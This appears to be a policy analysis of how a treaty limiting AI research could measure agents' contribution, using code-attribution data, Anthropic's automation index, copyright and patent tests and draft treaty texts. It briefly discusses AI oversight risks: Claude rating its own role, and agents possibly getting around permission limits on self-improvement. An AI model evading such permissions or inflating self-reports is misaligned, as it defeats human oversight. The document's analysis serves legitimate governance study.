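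Horikawa and colleagues couldn't tell how much people had edited the code before committing it, or whether a person or the agent had proposed the refactoring, so they describe the work as collaborative. Their results may also differ for AI research, which mostly uses Python.

### When a person tidies an agent's code

Blame misattributes code in the opposite direction when a person edits an agent's work. If an agent had written the 1,000-line program and Jonas Berg had renamed the variable, which most code editors can do with one command, blame would attribute 40% of the lines to him. If blame skipped his commit, it would attribute those lines to the agent again. A rule on refactoring should therefore treat people and agents alike, as the Linux guidelines on tool-generated content roughly do.

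The last editor may also be an automated tool that isn't an agent. Piirainen reports that in one month Bun received 15,800 commits from an account called robobun, 1,600 from autofix-ci and 790 from Sumner. Judging by its name, autofix-ci makes routine corrections automatically, so blame could list it in place of an agent, as happened with the formatter in the 26-line example.

### Exempting changes that preserve behaviour

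A treaty could exempt every change that leaves a program's behaviour the same. Agents' renames would then never count as research, and laboratories could freely use agents to maintain old code. But the treaty would also exempt speedups, because people don't usually regard speed as part of a program's behaviour. If an agent halved a training program's running time without changing its output, the laboratory could run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This is a realistic task for agents, and Anthropic tests its models on speeding up training code.

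In Sumner's benchmarks, Bun 1.4.0 handled between 2.8% and 4.8% more web requests per second than the last Zig version. He attributes the gain to Rust's ability to optimise code across languages, though the new version also contained other changes. A 4.8% increase in the speed of a training program would let a laboratory run 1,048 experiments a month instead of 1,000. Later improvements to Bun's memory management had a larger effect. Sumner and colleagues report that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%.

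Verifying that behaviour has stayed the same is also hard. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks, and the port passed them all despite the 19 regressions. Techzine reports critics' claims that the developers adapted some tests to suit the Rust version. Sumner says they skipped or deleted none, which doesn't rule out changes to the tests. A laboratory that controlled its own tests could largely decide what counted as the same behaviour.

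The exemption would also give laboratories a reason to split up their work. An agent could reorganise a training system, without changing its results, until a new method needed only one more line, which a person could then type. The agent's work would be exempt, and the new method would appear to be entirely human-written.

A narrower exemption could cover only commits that rename, move or reformat code and do nothing else. The inspector could check a commit by running the program before and after it and comparing the output, running time and memory use. A rename should leave all three almost unchanged, but a commit that made a training program faster would fail the test even if the output was identical. If the treaty limits agents' labour, laboratories should still report the exempt work, because researchers can do other things when agents take over maintenance.

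## Anthropic's two measures, code written and work led

In the port of Bun, agents wrote almost all of the new code while one person made the large decisions. Anthropic, which owns Bun, has published two sets of figures about its own work, one measuring how much code Claude wrote and the other closer to measuring control. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's September figures for AI research and development (R&D), which show that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February.

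| What Anthropic measured | Date | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into production | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| All code, including scripts and experiments (an estimate by the company's leaders) | By June 2026 | 90% or more |
| R&D work on which Claude at least "collaborates" | August 2026 | Over 90% |
| R&D work that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% |
| R&D work that Claude does fully autonomously | August 2026 | None |

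Suppose a treaty capped agents' share of a laboratory's work at half. Anthropic would exceed the cap if the treaty counted code, or if it counted every task on which Claude does large parts of the work. It would be well under the cap if the treaty counted only the tasks that Claude leads. The code figures are a few months older than the task figures, but Claude's share of the code is unlikely to have fallen over the summer, so the dates don't explain the gap between them.

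### How Anthropic credits lines to Claude

A note in the June essay defines the 80% figure as the share of lines merged into production, the code behind Anthropic's live systems, that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution software misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include some that ordinary programs generated and no person typed.

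An invented batch of 1,000 merged lines shows how much this could matter. The software credits 800 lines to Claude and misses another 60 that Claude wrote. Ordinary programs generated 90 more, and people typed the last 50. The published share would be 80%. It would be 86% if the software caught every line Claude wrote, and 95% if Anthropic also left the generated code out of the total. People typed the same 50 lines in every case. The note also has no rule for mixed lines, which made a large difference in the Agent Trace example.

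In reports on the essay, The Next Web put Claude's share at 80%, while The Decoder's headline put it at over 90%. The higher number probably comes from the same note, which mentions that Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated the share at 90% or more. Their estimate covers scripts and experimental code, much of which may never reach production.

The wider estimate is more relevant to a limit on AI research, though it is less exact. The production figure leaves out scripts that researchers use for one experiment and never merge, but it includes repairs to Anthropic's products that have little to do with research.

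### The caveat about counting lines

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than that.

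Because engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, Claude's share could have reached 80% without people writing much less than before. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the company's code. She now merges 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines a day that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude, compared with her total of 100 in 2024. People didn't write all of these lines, since some are generated code or lines that the software missed. One employee also said in May that they had not written any code for about five months. An inspector who saw only the 80% share would not know whether agents had replaced human work or added to it.

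Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The discussion of his post includes a limiting case. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore doesn't fit these assumptions. Coding may have taken far more than half her time, agents may have sped up the other work as well, or much of the new code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

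In one of Anthropic's examples of such additional code, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It was a great deal of labour but involved few research decisions, if any. It may also have added little to the line count, because fixes are often short.

### How the R&D Automation Index works

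Anthropic's second measure, the R&D Automation Index, rates tasks instead of counting text. Anthropic introduced the index on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic calls the ratings automation levels, or AL:

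| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work stays the same |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
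| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

These levels can distinguish between tasks even when the resulting commits are identical. If Mira Osei tells an agent to raise the learning rate linearly over 2,000 steps, the task is probably at AL3. If she only asks for a more stable training run and the agent arrives at the same solution, it is probably at AL4.

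The boundary between AL4 and AL5 is less clear. Epoch AI's top level allows "little" human involvement. But according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's top level would require an AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. If Berg approves an agent's finished work after a glance, Epoch AI's wording could put the task at AL5, while Anthropic's would keep it at AL4. An inspector can therefore learn little about nominal approval from the finding that Claude does no measured work fully autonomously.

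IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic produced the ratings:

1. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the narrowest categories and the rest are broader groups.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks.
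4. A separate copy of Claude judged the automation level.

Each of the narrowest categories therefore covers about 40 sampled tasks on average. To turn the ratings into a single percentage, someone also has to decide how much each category counts. An invented laboratory with three kinds of work shows how far the answer can move:

| Work | Level | Number of tasks | Share of staff time before agents |
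|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | AL4 | 600 | 20% |
| Writing code for experiments | AL3 | 350 | 50% |
| Choosing experiments | AL2 | 50 | 30% |

Agents lead one of the three kinds of work. The share of work they lead is 60% if every task counts equally, 33% if every category does, and 20% if the weights follow staff time. An inspector would need the weights as well as the ratings, and a treaty that capped the share would have to fix both.

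Laboratories automate different kinds of work at very different rates. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents, working alone, had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A company could raise its overall figure just by having agents monitor more runs.

Weighting by the amount of work would also give little weight to the choices that treaty negotiators might most want to protect. Anthropic's June essay describes setting the direction of research as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If the weights followed that fraction, the index would rise by less than ten points even when agents took over every choice of direction.

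The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may likewise exaggerate the change in how people worked. By August, more than 64% of the work was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If much of it was already there in February, a modest improvement across many tasks could have moved a quarter of the work up to the leading level. Under a treaty, the share could also fall with little change in the work. If every narrow category counted equally, a 26% share would mean about 98 of the 378 categories, and a laboratory with a cap of 25% could comply by regrading four of them as collaboration.

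### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude rated its own role. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge helps only if the two copies don't make the same mistakes. Both might overrate Claude's contribution, or underrate it because people who write "we fixed the training run" in Slack often don't mention which part an agent did. Having people rate a sample of the tasks, without seeing Claude's grades, would show which error is more common.

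Some uncertainty would remain even with human raters, because choosing a level requires judgement. Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective". It also warns that a list of tasks based on how people work today could miss progress if AI systems do research in a completely different way. Some tasks might disappear instead of being automated. For example, agents may not need memos to share their findings with one another.

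Outsiders have also asked for more data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used little of Anthropic's data because it did not match OpenAI's in detail or quality. Anthropic accepts that comparisons between laboratories are unreliable because there is no standard method, and it presents the index as a prototype. Its main answer to doubts about self-assessment is a plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams. It also expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow frontier AI development.

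METR tested outside evaluation in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it examined a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Independent access can reduce reliance on a company's word, but it won't always settle whether a laboratory has passed a limit, so a treaty would need to give someone the authority to decide.

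### Who chooses what to study and what to try

Anthropic's June essay also contains more direct evidence about research decisions. Anthropic researchers examined real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which people were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked out 129 moments when a person took a detour that set the session back, showed several Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step.

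Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The selection favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%. If every research choice is of one of these two kinds, and the 20% also applies to Mythos Preview, the model would beat people overall only if they could have done better on more than about two-thirds of their choices. No one carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing a real step with a proposal.

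The test measures whether Claude could make good decisions, not whether Anthropic lets it make them. Anthropic's training-code test comes closer to showing how people and Claude divide the work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

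In this test, people choose the goal and how to measure success. Claude chooses each change, runs it, times it and decides what to try next. Claude would account for nearly all the decisions if an inspector counted every one, but for none if she counted only the choice of what to investigate.

Agents had more freedom in a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. On the project's scale, 0% was the weak model's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% over a combined 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer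 cleanly to full-scale models.

A rule that reserved the choice of problem for people would have allowed this project, but one that reserved the choice of experiments would have prohibited it. The scoring rules also gave people more influence than a list of experiments would suggest, because the agents could tell from the score whether an idea had worked. Much AI research has no such score, so someone has to judge whether a result is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

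In September, OpenAI said it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system would probably be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people directed it. The company's November report suggests that such work still often needs people. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Even an agent that finishes a task alone may have had no part in choosing it.

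Any count of decisions also needs a minimum size for the decisions it includes. By Raj's account, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any time in August, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If those agents made all of them, each made about 45 an hour on average. Most must have been small steps, such as choosing which file to open. A total that combined these with larger decisions, such as changing a training method, would mostly measure how busy the agents were.

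### Why the evidence lies outside the repository

A repository, which stores a project's code and history, contains the results of choices but not the alternatives. If Osei's commit adds a gradual rise in the learning rate, it doesn't show whether she considered other methods. Some decisions don't change any files. For example, a team may abandon a line of research after a disappointing result, and that decision could affect the laboratory more than any commit the team made that month.

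Anthropic's use of Slack and other work records for its index suggests what an inspector would have to collect. For Osei's commit, she might look at four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research plans | Whether Osei had chosen the method before the agent began | An agent may have drafted the plan |
| Prompts and session logs | Whether she named the method or only the goal | She may have taken the idea from an earlier session |
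| Messages between staff | Who interpreted the results and decided to keep the change | Staff may have settled it in conversation |
| Interviews | Whether she can explain why she rejected the alternatives | She may misremember, or protect her employer |

When a record was written matters as much as what it says. If the agent proposed the method at 10:00 and Osei wrote it into the plan at 11:00, an inspector who saw only the plan would credit her with the agent's idea. The inspector would need copies that neither the researcher nor the agent could alter, with a reliable time on each.

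Interviews and surveys need particular care. In a May review of an earlier risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR found the sample too small and the questions poorly framed and not detailed enough. Its past research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. An earlier study by Anthropic combined a staff survey with interviews and data from Claude Code sessions, which at least lets a researcher compare what people report with what they did. For example, Osei might sincerely say that she chose all her experiments when her prompts show that she approved an agent's list.

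This evidence is also much more sensitive than a count of lines. Research plans and messages can reveal a laboratory's best ideas, including failed ones that a competitor would want to avoid. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing. Governments that relied on such an inspection would have to either accept its findings without seeing most of the evidence or agree on a small group of people who could see all of it.

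## How copyright and patent law divide mixed human and machine work

Courts and government offices already use two tests to separate a person's contribution from a machine's. The copyright test is who created the expression in a work, such as the wording of a program. The patent test is who conceived an invention, such as the method the program carries out. Lawmakers designed both bodies of law to encourage new work by giving people exclusive rights, not to measure how much machines do. Even so, the copyright test resembles counting lines, and the patent test resembles counting decisions.

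### Prompts, edits and arrangement

Under U.S. copyright law, only a person can be an author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this rule to works made with generative AI. Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A work needs only a little creativity to qualify, but effort without creativity is not enough.

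The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces. In its view, a prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how to express it. To illustrate, the Office gave Google's Gemini a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture lacked the highly detailed wood that the prompt asked for and included a human hand that the prompt didn't mention. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. The Office compares rewriting a prompt to rolling the dice again, and it doesn't consider choosing the best result to be authorship either.

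Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, telling the Office that a person should count as the author if her instructions were detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. The Office found that users of current systems lack the necessary control, but accepted that better technology might change this. The scholars' argument may be a little stronger for code, because a prompt can specify exactly what a function must do and which tests it must pass, although the agent would still choose how to write it.

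Court rulings on commissioned work support the Office's view. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a federal appeals court rejected a party's claim to be an author of software it had commissioned, because the party had supplied only the idea. In *Andrien*, another court decided for a man who had directed a printer to rescale and print a collection of maps. He was the author because he had specified the details and the printer only carried them out mechanically. An agent that turns a paragraph of instructions into 300 lines of code does much more than the printer did.

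A person who edits AI output can own her edits if they are creative enough, but not the AI text around them. She can also own a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated pieces. For example, the Copyright Office's registration of one comic book covers the author's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from the image generator Midjourney. By analogy, if Mira Osei chose 12 functions from a large number written by agents and organised them into a program, she might own the arrangement without owning any of the functions. Selecting and arranging only two or three pieces generally wouldn't be creative enough to give her ownership.

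The reverse case, in which AI changes a person's work, is closer to refactoring. One artist had an AI system turn her line drawing of a masked face with roses into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still clearly perceptible in the result. Another applicant used AI to give his photograph the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the Office refused to register the image because the photograph was not clearly visible in it. Under this approach, Osei would remain the author of her training program after an agent renamed a variable, whatever Git blame showed. The port of Bun is a harder case because it kept the structure of the Zig code but little of its wording.

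The Office also distinguishes between using AI to assist a person and using it to make expressive choices in that person's place. The distinction depends on how someone uses the system, not the type of system. A treaty could treat autocomplete the same way, roughly as the Linux guidelines on tool-generated content do, but an inspector would then have to examine each use instead of sorting tools into categories in advance.

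### The duty to disclose and disclaim

Copyright exists as soon as someone writes down an original work, but American owners need to apply for registration before they can enforce it in court. If the work contains more than a minimal ("de minimis") amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must disclose this, briefly describe what a person contributed, and disclaim the rest. The Copyright Office applies the same rule to material by other authors and to work that is no longer under copyright. It doesn't define "minimal" as a percentage or a number of lines.

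An applicant who had lightly edited an agent's program could therefore claim "human edits to AI-generated code" and disclaim everything else, without marking each line. The description might be accurate whether she had edited 20 lines or 2,000, so an inspector couldn't use it to calculate the agent's share.

The disclaimer is central to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a Colorado federal case. In 2022, Jason Allen prompted Midjourney for a set of images, picked one, and revised it with Photoshop and image-enlarging software. He applied to register the result as a whole. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen's changes added new creative authorship, and the Office would have registered them if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, the Office refused the application, and he sued in September 2024.

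Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026, but *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 25 November. If Allen wins, prompts and selection may count for more than the Office now allows.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* settled a simpler question, whether a work can be copyrighted when its named creator is an AI system. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image he credited to his system, the Creativity Machine. PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) recounts that the Copyright Office refused and that a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. In 2025, the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed, holding that a copyrighted work must be "authored in the first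 instance by a human being." It denied Thaler's requests for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026.

The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still consider the human authorship requirement in another case. The ruling also gives little guidance on mixed code. Thaler maintained that he played no part in making the image, so the courts didn't have to decide how much human involvement would be enough. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* makes the same point.

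### Other countries' answers

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result on facts similar to Allen's. A man had made an image with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Like the American courts, the court accepted that an author must be human. But it found that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual achievement, and it recognised him as the author. The US Copyright Office would probably have treated the prompts as repeated tries at a random result, not as authorship. The Beijing ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

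British law differs more sharply because a 1988 provision protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Their author is legally the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". If the provision applies to coding agents, Osei or her employer could be the author of everything her agents write. The U.S. Copyright Office reported in January 2025 that it was still unclear how the provision applied to AI, and that the British government had opened a new consultation on it in December 2024.

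An international agreement therefore couldn't simply rely on each country's copyright law, because two laboratories that worked in the same way could report opposite results. If Osei edited 20 lines of a 300-line program that an agent had written, she would be the author of at most 7% of the lines under the American approach, but she might be the author of all of them under the British provision.

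### Conception in patent law

Thaler also tried to have an AI system recognised as an inventor. In 2022, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled that only people can be inventors. A person qualifies by conceiving the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) requires an inventor who uses AI to have a settled idea of a particular solution. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that putting it into practice would take only ordinary skill, without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must also be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she can't later prove she had it.

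A person can therefore be the inventor even if a machine did all the building and testing. If Osei has worked out a complete training method, she is still its inventor when an agent writes the code and runs the trials. But if the agent has to run hundreds of experiments to find a version that works, her idea was probably not complete when she handed it over.

The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that applied the *Pannu* factors to people who had worked with AI. These factors come from a 1998 case about joint inventors. They require each inventor to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must also be significant in quality compared with the whole invention, and must go beyond explaining what experts already know. The USPTO now applies the factors only when more than one person contributed, because an AI system can't be a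 joint inventor. For one person working with AI, it considers only whether that person conceived the invention.

The new test may be easier to pass in practice, although read literally it could be harder, because it requires a complete idea of the invention rather than a significant contribution to it. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see a change in emphasis but not in the underlying law, and write that the USPTO is encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

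The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas", but still classes them as tools of the person who conceived the invention. This is harder to apply when an agent suggests the whole method and the researcher adopts it. The guidance cites old rulings that allow inventors to use other people's ideas and advice, which favours the researcher. But it also explains that an applicant for a plant patent must have contributed to creating the plant, as well as recognising that it was unique. By analogy, Osei probably wouldn't become the inventor of an agent's method just by noticing that it worked.

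### One method and 300 lines of code

Suppose Osei has an idea for making training faster. The program will skip any example the model has answered correctly three times in a row, and bring it back 1,000 steps later. She describes the rule to an agent, which writes all 300 lines and tests them. She then edits 20 lines.

Under copyright law, the 280 untouched lines have no author. The 20 edited lines are Osei's if her changes are creative enough, which they may not be if she only corrected a number or renamed a variable. Her idea for the method makes no difference, because copyright doesn't protect ideas. Under patent law, she is the inventor of the method if it is new and otherwise eligible, no matter who typed the code.

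Small changes to the story affect the two results separately:

| What happened | Lines Osei can claim under copyright | Who conceived the method |
|---|---|---|
| Osei specifies the rule, the agent writes the code, and she edits 20 lines | At most 20 | Osei |
| Osei asks for faster training, the agent finds the rule and writes the code, and she edits 20 lines | At most 20 | Probably no person |
| The agent finds the rule and explains it, and Osei writes all 300 lines | Up to 300 | Probably no person |

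Copyright law treats the first two cases the same, although the agent made the main discovery in only one of them. Patent law treats the last two the same, although the agent wrote all the code in one and none in the other.

An edit can also matter to both tests. If one of Osei's 20 lines brought examples back sooner whenever the model's error rose, that line might be an important part of the invention, though it would still be only one line of her expression.

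### Why the tests don't transfer directly

If a treaty capped "agent-authored code" without defining the term, a laboratory could argue that it had none, because an AI system can't be an author under US law. Likewise, an agent that devised every experiment would still be a tool under the USPTO's guidance. A treaty would have to define agents' work by what the agents did and expressly exclude national rules on authorship and inventorship.

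An inspector also couldn't find the agents' share by subtracting the code that people can claim. Code may lack copyright because an agent wrote it, because an ordinary program generated it, or because a person wrote something too routine to be creative. If Osei wrote 100 routine lines by hand and an agent wrote 200, an inspector using this method could attribute all 300 to the agent. Patents would account for even less of the work, because most commits contain no invention and many research decisions don't produce one.

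Applicants for copyrights and patents have an incentive to overstate the human role in their work. A laboratory under a cap on agents' work would have the same incentive with inspectors, so its patent applications would be poor evidence of who had the ideas. Intellectual property law partly remedies this problem, because a competitor accused of copying can argue in its defense that no person wrote the code or conceived the invention, and a court can order the owner to produce records. A treaty would need to give someone other than the laboratory a similar motive to challenge its claims and similar access to its records.

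Both offices rely heavily on what applicants tell them. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, based on their contents and any later correspondence. By January 2026, it had registered thousands of works made with AI, but that number doesn't show how many applicants didn't disclose their use of AI. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* describes the system as running "more or less on the honor system" and notes that the Office learned about the comic book's AI images only after first registering the book. Patent examiners presume that the people named in an application are the real inventors. The Linux kernel's sign-off similarly depends on a contributor's own statement.

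Closer examination mostly happens when someone objects, and it is slow. Thaler's copyright case took more than seven years from his application to the Supreme Court's refusal. Allen has waited more than four years since he applied. The delay matters more for a laboratory that changes its code all day than for a single picture. If a laboratory merged 1,000 changes a day and an examiner needed an hour to decide who contributed what to each, it would take 125 examiners working eight hours a day to keep up. Many laboratories would also never file an application for most of their code, because copyright doesn't depend on registration and they can keep the code secret.

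The disclosure threshold would work badly for individual changes. An amount of AI text that is minimal in a large program may be an entire one-line commit, and that line may contain the new method. If a treaty applied the threshold to the whole program, a laboratory could add many such lines without disclosing any. If it applied the threshold to each commit, almost every commit that an agent had contributed to would exceed it.

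The distinction between a particular solution and a general goal is probably the most useful part to borrow. It could help an inspector decide whether a person or an agent chose a method. Anthropic's index separates collaborating from leading at roughly the same point. The inspector would again need a record that Osei had written before the agent started.

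## Treaty wordings for AI research and older arms-control counting rules

Some proposals to limit AI research would restrict certain subjects for everyone, while others depend on how much people take part. In an invented case for comparing them, Mira Osei asks an agent to make training cheaper. The agent tries several hundred ideas and finds a method that cuts the computing power needed to train a general-purpose model by 90%. It writes the code and opens a pull request, which Jonas Berg reads, approves and merges. None of the texts below defines agent-authored code, so this section infers from each text's wording how it would treat the pull request.

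### A ban by subject

The most detailed text is the draft agreement that Scher uses as a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), published it as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article VIII restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It lists four subjects:

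- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- Training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the agreement's limits on computing power
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A technical body would sort the restricted research into work that each country must monitor and work it must prevent "by any entity within its jurisdiction".

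The agent's method would fall under the first item even if Osei had typed every line. Berg's approval wouldn't help the laboratory. Article VIII also forbids countries to assist prohibited research and lists supervising it as a form of assistance, so a national law based on the draft might penalise the reviewer too. The laboratory couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that an agent isn't an "entity", because the laboratory runs the agent and is itself an entity.

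A ban by subject also has a boundary problem. The draft covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. A 90% saving surely qualifies and a 10% saving probably doesn't, but ten successive savings of 10% reduce the total by about 65%. The technical body would have to decide whether to judge them separately or together, and the draft lets it revise the categories as conditions change.

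*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about superintelligence, is stricter. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI development more efficient, so even a 10% saving would count. It defines those methods to include training algorithms and data selection, but not techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. An agent that became a better researcher by rewriting its own instructions would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. The commentary on the institute's version does cover advances in inference (running a finished model).

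Article IX, on verification, is less neutral between people and agents. It suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think tracking many of the top researchers may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Employment records would reveal much less about a laboratory whose agents did the research. The draft is meant to take effect before that happens, and its commentary says that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to advance superintelligence substantially. That judgement looks dated given Anthropic's more recent figures, which have Claude leading about a quarter of the company's R&D. Embedded auditors would still be useful because they could inspect the agents' work directly.

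### Approval and assistance

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of its red lines depends on the human role: an AI must not "be able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Osei's agent raises this question because it changes how the laboratory will train another model rather than altering its own parameters. The Beijing scientists partly answered the question by including the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The agent's method would count if the laboratory used it to train such a model, but perhaps not if the new model was much weaker than the agent.

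Berg's approval is explicit, so it meets half of the condition. It is less clear whether anyone gave assistance. Osei set the goal and the laboratory supplied the chips, but if that counts as assistance, almost every agent has it and the requirement excludes almost nothing. If assistance means doing a substantial part of the research, the pull request fails the test, because the agent found the method and wrote the code. The "and" between the two terms suggests that approval alone shouldn't be enough. The scientists didn't define either term or address nominal approval, which would satisfy a literal reading.

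They also did not specify when approval must come. By the time Berg opened the pull request, the agent had run several hundred experiments, and some may already have produced better models. If people must approve each experiment in advance, the laboratory broke the rule long before the merge.

The words "be able to" may matter more than "approval". Read literally, they refer to what the agent could do, regardless of what it did. If its account had permission to start training runs and merge code alone, the laboratory would be in violation even if Berg approved every change. An inspector could check those permissions without knowing who wrote the code, but she would also have to test whether the agent could get around them, which is harder.

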